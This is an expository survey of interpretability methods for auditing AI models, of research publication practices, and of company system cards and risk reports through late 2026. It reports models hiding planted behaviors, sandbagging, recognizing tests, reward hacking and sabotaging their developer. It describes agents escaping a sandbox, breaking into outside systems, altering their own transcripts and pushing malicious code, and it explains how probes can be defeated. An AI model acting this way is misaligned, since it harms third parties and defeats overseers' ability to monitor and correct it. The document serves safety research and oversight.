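Many altered models differ from an ordinary model only by a short period of fine-tuning, so an auditor can compare the two versions. Shone and Dunlap did this neuron by neuron in November 2026 and found that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons that already had a role, so existing descriptions of those neurons can suggest what the fine-tuning did.

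A Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the details of their audits. They collected 68 sets of fine-tuned weights, of which 63 were public and five were their own. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behavior and ten did not. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
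| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the main change that fine-tuning made | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

Neurons therefore added 14 percentage points to a simpler method that also compares the two versions. This substantial gain is a better estimate of what neurons contribute than the rise from 40% to 75%. AuditBench's best tool reached 58%, but with different models, auditors and grading, so the two scores are weak evidence of which method is better.

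One of the models would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times, so internal evidence had a clear advantage over those outputs alone.

### From planted problems to natural ones

A win in an auditing game shows that a particular investigator, using particular tools, can find a particular kind of problem. Natural problems may be harder to find than planted ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences contained traces of the fine-tuning data even on the first few words of random text, and steering the model with them produced text resembling that data. A problem that developed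 gradually throughout training might leave no such concentrated trace, and there might be no earlier version of the model without the problem to use for comparison.

Investigators in a game also usually know there is something to find. The AuditBench agent was told to identify a planted behavior and was not penalized for its nine wrong guesses. In a real audit, each wrong guess could lead a team to investigate a problem that does not exist. Honesty steering, for example, often made models report faults they did not have.

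To measure false alarms, researchers need to include models without a planted problem. Shone and Dunlap included ten such models, but the success rates above cover only the other 58. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models, only some of which concealed their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the ones that did.

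Even an ordinary model may have problems. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the oddities that Llama already had, so an agent could find a real fault and still fail because it was not the planted one. Planted problems can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train many of these models not to confess, while a model with a natural problem might describe it when asked.

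Repeating an audit helps only if someone can recognize the right answer. If an agent with an NLA wins 15% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one win in ten runs is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. In a game, the grader picks out the correct report, but an auditor of a released model would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need other evidence to choose among them.

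How much a failed search should reassure a developer depends on how often the audit would have found a problem that was there. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden problem and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 75% of problems, the chance that a model has one after a failed search is:

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) = 2.7%

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden problem, and an audit that would find only 22% of such problems finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. That 22% was the average across tools for the hardest group in AuditBench. Nobody knows what share of natural problems an audit would find, so a developer cannot simply use the rate from a game. More searches with the same tools may not help, because they can all miss the same problem. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally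 with everyone else, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped the auditing agent find this.

A developer can get a better estimate by planting problems in its own models and giving the models to its usual auditors. Anthropic has done this with three versions of an internal model, each trained to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this mainly when Anthropic's own staff used them, as a model hostile to its developer might. However, Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade the audit, so even a perfect result would not show that its auditors could catch a model that tried to do either.

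## How research teams publish, review and replicate results

Much interpretability research first appears on company websites, on forums or as preprints, which are papers posted before a journal or conference has accepted them. Readers cannot assume that this work has passed peer review, in which independent researchers criticize a paper before publication. They have to judge it by how much evidence the team shows, who else has looked at it, and whether outsiders can repeat the experiment.

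### From a journal to a company website

The Circuits thread opened in March 2020 in the online journal Distill. Its organizers wanted to work out what each neuron and connection does in InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. They published short interactive articles, most of them on one circuit or one family of neurons. Some articles gave unusually complete evidence. One sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into groups, so readers saw more than the best examples. For another, the researchers worked out an algorithm from the network's weights, then built a small network by hand using the same ideas.

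Review was lighter than at most journals. Earlier authors in the thread decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill also invited comments from experts in neighboring fields. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes one by two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, who saw a "striking parallel" between InceptionV1's grouping of related features in one branch and the separation of pathways in the human cortex. Such a comment adds context but is not a check on the experiments. Because the model was public, readers could do some checking themselves, and they could report mistakes on the code-sharing site GitHub.

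The journal Distill stopped taking new work in July 2021. Its volunteer editors said in a farewell article (Distill, 2021) that they had burned out. They had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a submission that they might have to reject. They had also come to doubt that authors needed a journal. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and two colleagues, who drafted the article, expected most researchers to publish their own papers and to ask colleagues for criticism first. In their experience, informal review was faster and more useful than journal review, because the reviewers wanted to help someone they knew. They suspected that journal review was not very good at catching errors, but gave no data on this. A weakness of informal review is that authors choose their own critics. The editors acknowledged that journals can push competing groups to engage with each other's objections.

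Olah had by then co-founded Anthropic, whose interpretability team opened the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021. The company runs the website itself, so no outside editor can reject an article. The first items included a long paper on small transformers, exercises, some "very rough" talks and a description of the team's internal software. The team sometimes invited outside criticism. Elhage and colleagues, for example, published comments and replications by other researchers below their 2022 paper on superposition. Replication was practical because the networks were small enough for anyone to train. The later papers on Claude are also long and detailed, but outsiders cannot rerun the main experiments because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

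### Short notes, negative results and essays

In May 2023 Anthropic began publishing Circuits Updates, collections of short notes for other researchers. Some notes described projects that might become papers, and others made minor points that the team never expected to write up. Anthropic had published 17 collections by November 2025. In recent editions, it asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

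In a November 2025 note, Anthropic reported on why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who state a harmful purpose. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a harmful purpose was added to each question. The researchers traced the drop to a feature for refusing and offering an alternative, and suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%. They also reported that a second feature, for detecting harm, seemed to work together with the first, but suppressing it on the correct answer did not consistently help. The only reviewer the note names is an editor from the same company, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Haiku.

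Outsiders have a better chance of replicating a June 2026 note by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, because it used an open Qwen model and a public collection of conversations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the average activation over a whole message instead of on single tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the new features as the better description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to identify the right message among ten, it was correct 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with ordinary ones. Reporting only the first result would have made the new method look better overall.

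Google DeepMind's interpretability team started posting similar progress updates in April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They included small studies, replications and negative results that did not meet the team's standard for a paper. In the March 2025 update, the team reported mainly negative results and announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues had reached similar results in a related study on public models, so readers had evidence beyond the team's own report.

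The team's December 2025 essay received a good deal of informal review. Sixteen people, including several Anthropic researchers, commented on drafts, and other researchers argued with it publicly below the text. Readers can follow only the public discussion, because the acknowledgments list the draft commenters' names but not what they said.

Cammarata, who had helped draft Distill's farewell, published the case for neurons in October 2026 in the same informal way. The essay and its companion paper are about open models that others can examine, and the anonymous researcher inneratom-ai soon corrected the paper's sparsity figure. The correction appeared in a separate post, so someone who reads only the paper may never see it.

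### What public tools changed

Few outside groups could afford to train large dictionaries for every model they wanted to study. Public collections such as Gemma Scope removed much of that cost. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such dictionaries, shows each latent's label and top examples, and visitors can test the latent on new text without writing code. Since 2025, visitors have also been able to make attribution graphs there for some open models, using the tools that Anthropic released.

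The main benefit of public releases is that outsiders can test a method without its developers' help. Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption in hundreds of public SAEs, and Chanin later used Gemma Scope to measure the noise in SAEBench. Lek and colleagues could count false claims in natural language autoencoders because Anthropic had released four of these autoencoders. But websites that display many latents also make it easy to pick a striking example, and readers cannot tell how many others the author looked at first.

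Released code is of limited help in checking a result, because rerunning it should give the same numbers but also repeats any mistakes. Miller and colleagues rebuilt earlier circuit experiments from scratch, which made it far easier to notice how much the results depended on the kind of ablation.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI system that evaluates interpretability research by running its code, and reports that crashes and weak reproducibility remain common. In one case, an AI research agent had given its circuit a score of 0.66, but three reruns gave 0.72. The mismatch is a problem even though the score rose, because the same procedure should have produced the same number. Some of the tested work came from AI agents, so the findings do not show how often these problems occur in papers by people.

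*Mechanist* (2026) sets AI systems the harder task of designing their own experiments to test the main claims of 16 recent papers, without access to the papers or their code. A different experiment that supports the same claim is stronger evidence than a successful rerun of the original. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system may have designed a bad experiment.

### Replicating a result from a closed model

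Attempts to repeat one of Anthropic's results from October 2025 show that replication depends heavily on access to the model. The company's researchers added a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to Claude's activations and asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the intervention and named the concept about 20% of the time. This could be evidence that models can report on their own internal states.

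*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports the same test on one of the largest open models. Llama met the criteria in none of 400 trials. With weak injections it did not mention the concept, and with strong ones it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The author, an independent researcher on a small budget, could afford to test only two concepts, on a compressed version of the model, and lists both limits as possible reasons for the failure. The result is good evidence against the idea that every large chat model has this ability, but it cannot show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude.

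*Introspection or entropy* reports a broader test, with 50 concepts and 14 open models. The test compared the models' answers to the question about injected thoughts with their answers to unrelated questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" On average, injecting a concept pushed the models toward "yes" about equally on both, although some models differed a great deal. The injection may therefore mostly make models less sure of "no", whatever the question.

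A researcher from a rival study then pointed out an important difference and confirmed it in the public code. In the new experiments, the vector stayed active while the model wrote its answer, which could itself make the model name the concept. In the rival study, the researchers switched the vector off before the model began its answer, so the two studies tested different things. Running the new controls on Claude would settle the question, but only Anthropic can do that.

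### What is known about internal practice

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described its working habits in the most detail. It aims to get a clear signal within two weeks of whether an idea is working, and to drop the idea otherwise. For open-ended exploration, it advises researchers to set a time limit and ask themselves every few days what they have found. When the time is up, it advises them to talk to someone outside the project, who has less reason to defend it. If they still have no objective task on which to test their findings, they should extend the exploration at most once. The team allows more time for slow work such as developing new model designs.

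Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores more freely and uses objective tasks mainly for final validation. The team studied the "Assistant" character for a month or two before it had something to test. Under Google DeepMind's advice, it would probably have used up its first period and its one extension by then. Neither team has published figures on the projects it dropped, so nobody knows how many equally vague projects failed, and the two approaches can't be compared by their results.

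AI companies do not publish their lab-meeting notes, most of their abandoned experiments or the objections colleagues raise before a paper appears. Even the Circuits Updates contain only what Anthropic chose to release. Readers therefore see successes without knowing how many attempts they took. In a rare exception, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

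In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that studies by leading experts benefit from rigorous internal verification, while the wider research community lacks this assurance. That may be true, but outsiders can judge these checks only by the resulting papers.

### Complaints about published work

In their survey, Barez and colleagues list several problems with how researchers report results. Papers often present carefully selected examples and leave out failures. Many do not compare a new method with simple baselines or say how much the results vary with training choices. Methods that could do the same job, such as steering a model, have different metrics because their developers first built them for different purposes. They also warn that researchers spend more effort showing that an explanation is easy to understand than that it is faithful,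 which rewards persuasive explanations.

Peer review does not reliably solve these problems. Lan and colleagues cite the example of two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper, in 2025, found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. Reviewers who see one paper at a time can easily miss a conflict like this.

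### Continuous review and replication groups

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where review continues after publication. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and partial results that are too small for a paper. Much of this material is now scattered across social media, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers cannot find it. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone disproved an assumption, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. Readers of the neuron paper could have learned of the corrected sparsity figure this way.

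Getting people to take part is difficult because checking someone else's work takes time and does little for a career. Lan and colleagues therefore suggest public profiles that give reviewers credit, but they concede that the platform still lacks the active users it needs. A related site, ARBOR, already lets researchers share unfinished experiments on reasoning models, but its purpose is collaboration rather than verification.

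zroe1, an organizer of Second Look Research, complained in *zroe1's Shortform* that several well-received safety papers were hard to replicate, and that one popular paper was mostly false and looked good only because of a very specific evaluation. The post did not name the paper, so readers cannot check the accusation. zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could test a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. According to *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*, Second Look Research's fellowship was one of two programs at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory in summer 2026.

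The fellows found code that was incomplete, closed or set up differently from the published experiment. Once they had a working version, they could often try a new model with a single command. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release would…* therefore proposes repeating selected experiments whenever a company releases a major model, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper. The group planned an autumn pilot with one part-time undergraduate. Writing up a replication sometimes took longer than the engineering, and cheap computing doesn't shorten the writing. Newer models may also recognize an experiment because their training data included descriptions of it.

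So far, this helps interpretability only indirectly. The group covers AI safety in general, and the examples it highlights test models' behavior and written reasoning, not circuits or SAEs.

### Standards for claims

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They count a claim as reproducible only if the same code gives the same numbers and the explanation also holds on different data.

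Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. Suppose a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and in the test sentences every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Rerunning the experiment on the same sentences would not show which, so researchers would need sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which a "refusal" feature found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

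Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus on the steps between an observation and a claim. Their principles ask researchers to do the following:

- Treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test.
- Distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses.
- Distinguish a component that matters from knowledge of what it does.
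- Work out how the components depend on one another.
- Check which parts of the explanation stay the same under other conditions.

At every step, they should also ask how far the result depends on the method of measurement.

Hu and colleagues take much of their argument from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other regions, so it did not reveal what the silenced region normally does. Ablating an attention head can mislead in a similar way, because other heads may compensate for the missing one. The principles Hu and colleagues propose would make it easier to see where an argument is incomplete, but they do not specify how strong the evidence for each step has to be.

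Barez and colleagues offer something closer to a reporting form, with scores for five aspects of any method:

| Aspect | Question | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between predicted and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which changing them has a real effect |
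| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between features found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand the explanation and benefit from it? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

Researchers would choose the behavior and the baselines first, then report all five aspects along with the failures. The last aspect, whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answers, is especially demanding. If people predict the answers correctly 62% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 8 percentage points. Most of the label scores described earlier measure whether a language model can match a label to a text, which is an easier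 test.

The form would make selective reporting harder, but it would not make all scores comparable. For example, it allows researchers measuring loss recovered to replace activations with zeros, averages or random noise, so two teams could follow the rules and still report different scores for the same dictionary. Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point. They acknowledge that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that running every test may take too many resources for large studies.

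These proposals are also less independent than a reader might assume from their number, because Fazl Barez, the survey's lead author, also co-wrote the papers by Lan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Orgad and colleagues.

### What researchers have adopted

Shared benchmarks are more widely used than shared reporting rules. Researchers use SAEBench to compare SAE designs, and the BlackboxNLP competition scored its entries on MIB's hidden examples. Public code and open models are common, and Second Look Research has carried out replications. The continuous-review platform is still a proposal. Lee and colleagues' criteria, Hu and colleagues' principles and the five-part framework are voluntary, and the last two date only from November 2026. Barez and colleagues followed some of their own advice in their survey, which marks whether the main works it cites have been formally published and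 comes with code that reproduces key findings.

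## What AI companies report about their models and goals

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's tests and risks. Most of these tests cover only what the model writes and does. Anthropic's cards now also include evidence from the model's activations, so interpretability has become part of the company's public case that a model is safe to release.

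### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its 0% score

A test of behavior can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company gave the model 100 invented scenarios designed to tempt it into a harmful action. Sonnet 4.5 never took the action, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test, so its good behavior may have depended on that suspicion.

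To find out, the researchers built steering vectors that they thought carried this suspicion. Some came from a single pair of sentences:

*v* = activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" − activation on "The following is a real scenario"

Steering the model away from the "fictional" side made it mention tests less often. With some vectors, it also took the harmful action up to 8% or 9% of the time, although most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Steering with random vectors had neither effect, which matters because any large change to a model's activations might make it behave worse. The result is good evidence that the score of 0% depended partly on something the chosen vectors changed, most plausibly the model's recognition of the test.

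The 8% figure probably overstates the typical effect, because the scenarios were unusually tempting and the figure is the highest from several settings. It does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave that often in ordinary use. The vectors may also have changed more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, not that the model was scheming. Even in the worst setting, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, which took the harmful action about 11% of the time.

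The figure could also be too low. A model that stops writing about tests may still recognize them, so the researchers may have removed only part of the effect. The original score also has some uncertainty due to chance, since a model that misbehaved in 3% of such scenarios would have about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this experiment as the main example to explain why it turned to practical tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda points out that nobody could have done the experiment a year earlier, because models did not yet show this kind of behavior. Nanda also argues that attempts at near-complete understanding contributed nothing to it, since the method that worked was a single subtraction. This describes the method fairly, but the subtraction required access to the model's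 activations, and someone who read only the model's answers would have seen a perfect score.

### System cards from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually said so when it suspected it was being tested. In early 2026, during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for suspicion the model didn't express. They found cases in which it seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The autoencoders' descriptions are often wrong in detail, so the team backed its main findings with other evidence.

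Anthropic extended this work to training with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on that model's card, the company chose SAE latents for concepts such as deception, distress, awareness of being tested and *reward hacking* (getting a high score by cheating). An automated system then regularly checked samples of the model's training transcripts for these latents. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, adds that the researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness to see whether the model's behavior changed, much as they had with Sonnet 4.5. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the same kind of analysis.

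Scanning transcripts this way can reveal a problem while developers can still change the training. A scan that finds nothing is less informative, because feature absorption can keep a deception latent from activating on some deceptive transcripts.

Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In the model's June 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough to stop it. However, a feature for rule-breaking could also be active because the model had just read a rule, so only an intervention on the feature could show that it affects the model's decision.

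Some of the cards' findings are percentages. Digital Applied (2026) reports in a company blog post about the Claude Fable 5 card that the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where cheating was a high risk. The model almost never stated this awareness, so the figure depends on how accurate the internal detector is.

Suppose that a detector finds 80% of real cases and flags 24% of all episodes. The true share *p* then depends on how often it raises false alarms:

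- With false alarms on 10% of the other episodes, 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.24, so *p* is 20%.
- With false alarms on 20% of the other episodes, 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.24, so *p* is about 7%.

The same headline figure could therefore describe a common problem or a fairly rare one. Measuring these error rates would require an independent record of unspoken awareness, which nobody has, so it is safer to use the figure to compare models than to treat it as an absolute rate.

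According to Lindsey's summary of the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes evidence from inside the model more important, because someone who monitors it by reading its reasoning could miss more of what led to an action.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

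According to Lindsey, OpenAI similarly found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors models that its own staff use. Probes on the models' activations form the first layer of monitoring, and AI reviewers and people investigate further. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

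A probe can work even if no one can explain the model, so OpenAI's use of probes is evidence that activations are useful for detection, but not that the company can explain what its monitors detect.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly publishes research updates and essays like those described earlier. These assess research methods and do not report on each new Gemini model before release. The three companies' publications are therefore hard to compare. Anthropic has written the most about particular models, but a company may use methods it doesn't describe publicly.

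### Amodei's aim for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for a checkup, like a brain scan, that would probably find many faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models.

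The same essay contains a more cautious forecast. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). The company's target was 2027, and Amodei worried that AI was advancing too quickly for the slower schedule to be enough.

Amodei's target is hard to grade because he did not define "reliably" or list the problems that count, and nobody knows what share of a model's naturally occurring problems any method finds. It is also unclear whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year.

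Amodei also proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed mandating the tests because the methods were so undeveloped that it was not clear what a law should require.

### The interpretability goal in Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic published a more specific goal in February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes these as goals on which the company will openly grade its progress, rather than hard commitments.

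The relevant goal was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Its target date was October 1, 2026. Anthropic planned to assess its models systematically, using interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to check the assessments by running them on deliberately misaligned models. The company had high confidence in the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts. One reason was that applying the techniques to a new model could take too long for the results to affect the decision to release it.

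Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that interpretability had become an important part of the company's assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. The company had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It gave no replacement goal and wrote that it was still considering which goals would help alignment most.

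Including interpretability evidence in every card is a partial success at best, because it is easier than showing that the evidence revealed something behavioral tests would have missed. Another goal on the same roadmap had a much clearer standard. Anthropic wanted its own method for finding jailbreaks to do at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It reported that an automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. A similar standard for interpretability could be the number of confirmed problems that only interpretability methods had found, such as the mistranslated training examples behind Opus 4.6's habit of switching languages.

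### The December 2026 priorities update

Lindsey's update of December 3, 2026 is the clearest statement of how Anthropic's ambitions have changed. The interpretability team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

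The team changed direction partly because full explanation was hard. Lindsey also argues that safety work needs interpretability now, because written reasoning may become less informative and recent incidents have created a need to explain why models misbehaved. The team still does basic research on how models reason and generalize.

The update does not formally assess whether Amodei's aim has been met, and a monitor could in principle detect most problems without being safe to rely on alone. But with less than a month until 2027, Anthropic has not published a detection rate showing that it has met the target.

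An unreliable monitor can still be worth running. Henry quotes Nanda's argument that interpretability adds value as one layer of defense if its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. For example, suppose a monitor that reads a model's output misses 20% of problems and an internal monitor misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 10%. If the internal monitor misses everything the output monitor misses, it adds no detections. Developers therefore need to know how much the two sets of misses overlap, as well as how accurate each monitor is.

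### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models as a whole are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October 2025, it released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues), along with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several arguments about misalignment, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the company's alignment assessment makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Interpretability supports only part of this case, so the conclusion could be right even if the interpretability evidence were weak. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more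 often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote a review for METR in October 2026 (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

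This judgment covers the evidence as a whole, so it does not show how much weight METR gives to interpretability. But it means that the internal evidence and all the behavioral tests together had not convinced the reviewers that the models were well aligned. An argument based on the models' limited abilities will weaken as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. For an earlier report on Opus 4.6, METR had received the unredacted text and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that that report generally represented the evidence clearly.

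METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything important to METR's findings. But the review covered how much AI speeds up AI research and did not check the interpretability evidence.

### Interpretability in reports on the 2026 incidents

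In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

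In this case, activations could have provided evidence unedited by the agents. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of interpretability in either. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that the company's own researchers could not run it either. Interpretability tools might not have helped much anyway. Henry notes that Google DeepMind's team had warned that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps in complex environments.

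OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running at the time, a problem that a better interpretability tool would not have solved.

Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate the company's own incidents. Lindsey writes that it invested significantly in two assessments. The first, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic looked for other cases by searching about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no further case of similar severity. This search used text, so the interpretability team helped explain the incidents but did not help find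 them.

The second assessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model tried to get an unrelated developer to accept harmful code.

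Anthropic and AISI found much less of this behavior in newer models. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognized the test. The same uncertainty applied to Sonnet 4.5's score of 0%. Steering the newer models away from recognizing tests could help resolve the uncertainty about them, but that requires access to their activations.

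### What outsiders cannot verify

Outside researchers don't have the weights of the leading closed models, so they can't repeat an experiment such as the one on Sonnet 4.5 with other vectors or scenarios. They also can't measure how often a production monitor is wrong, because they don't have access to the monitor or the private conversations it checks. Even a published error rate would depend on test cases the company chose.

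Jurkovic and colleagues saw some examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that even a careful reader of the public version could not have reached.

Anthropic (2026) says it removes parts of its public roadmap to protect valuable intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defenses. Its employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, receive the full version. For risk reports, Anthropic's policy also lists protecting details about training methods and partner organizations as a reason to remove material.

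A company that published its probes could make them easier to defeat. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's *recall*, the share of cases it catches, fell to zero. This required access to the probe or control over the model's training. The risk is a good reason to keep a monitor's details secret, but a weaker reason to withhold its overall error rate. Companies also have a commercial interest in protecting their intellectual property, and outsiders cannot tell whether security or commercial interest explains a particular omission.

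Researchers can test similar methods on models with public weights. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied three leading open models on three common tests for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Goodfire's researchers subtracted average activations on simple code examples to find a direction associated with cheating. Their probes caught some cases that monitors of written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent checks would be valuable, and other researchers can run them because the models are public. A successful replication would still not establish how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitors work on those companies' models.

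AISI's *Technical primer*, published on December 2, 2026, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Outside evaluators could learn more if a company let them test its monitors on cases they chose and publish the error rates, which would not require revealing how the monitors work.
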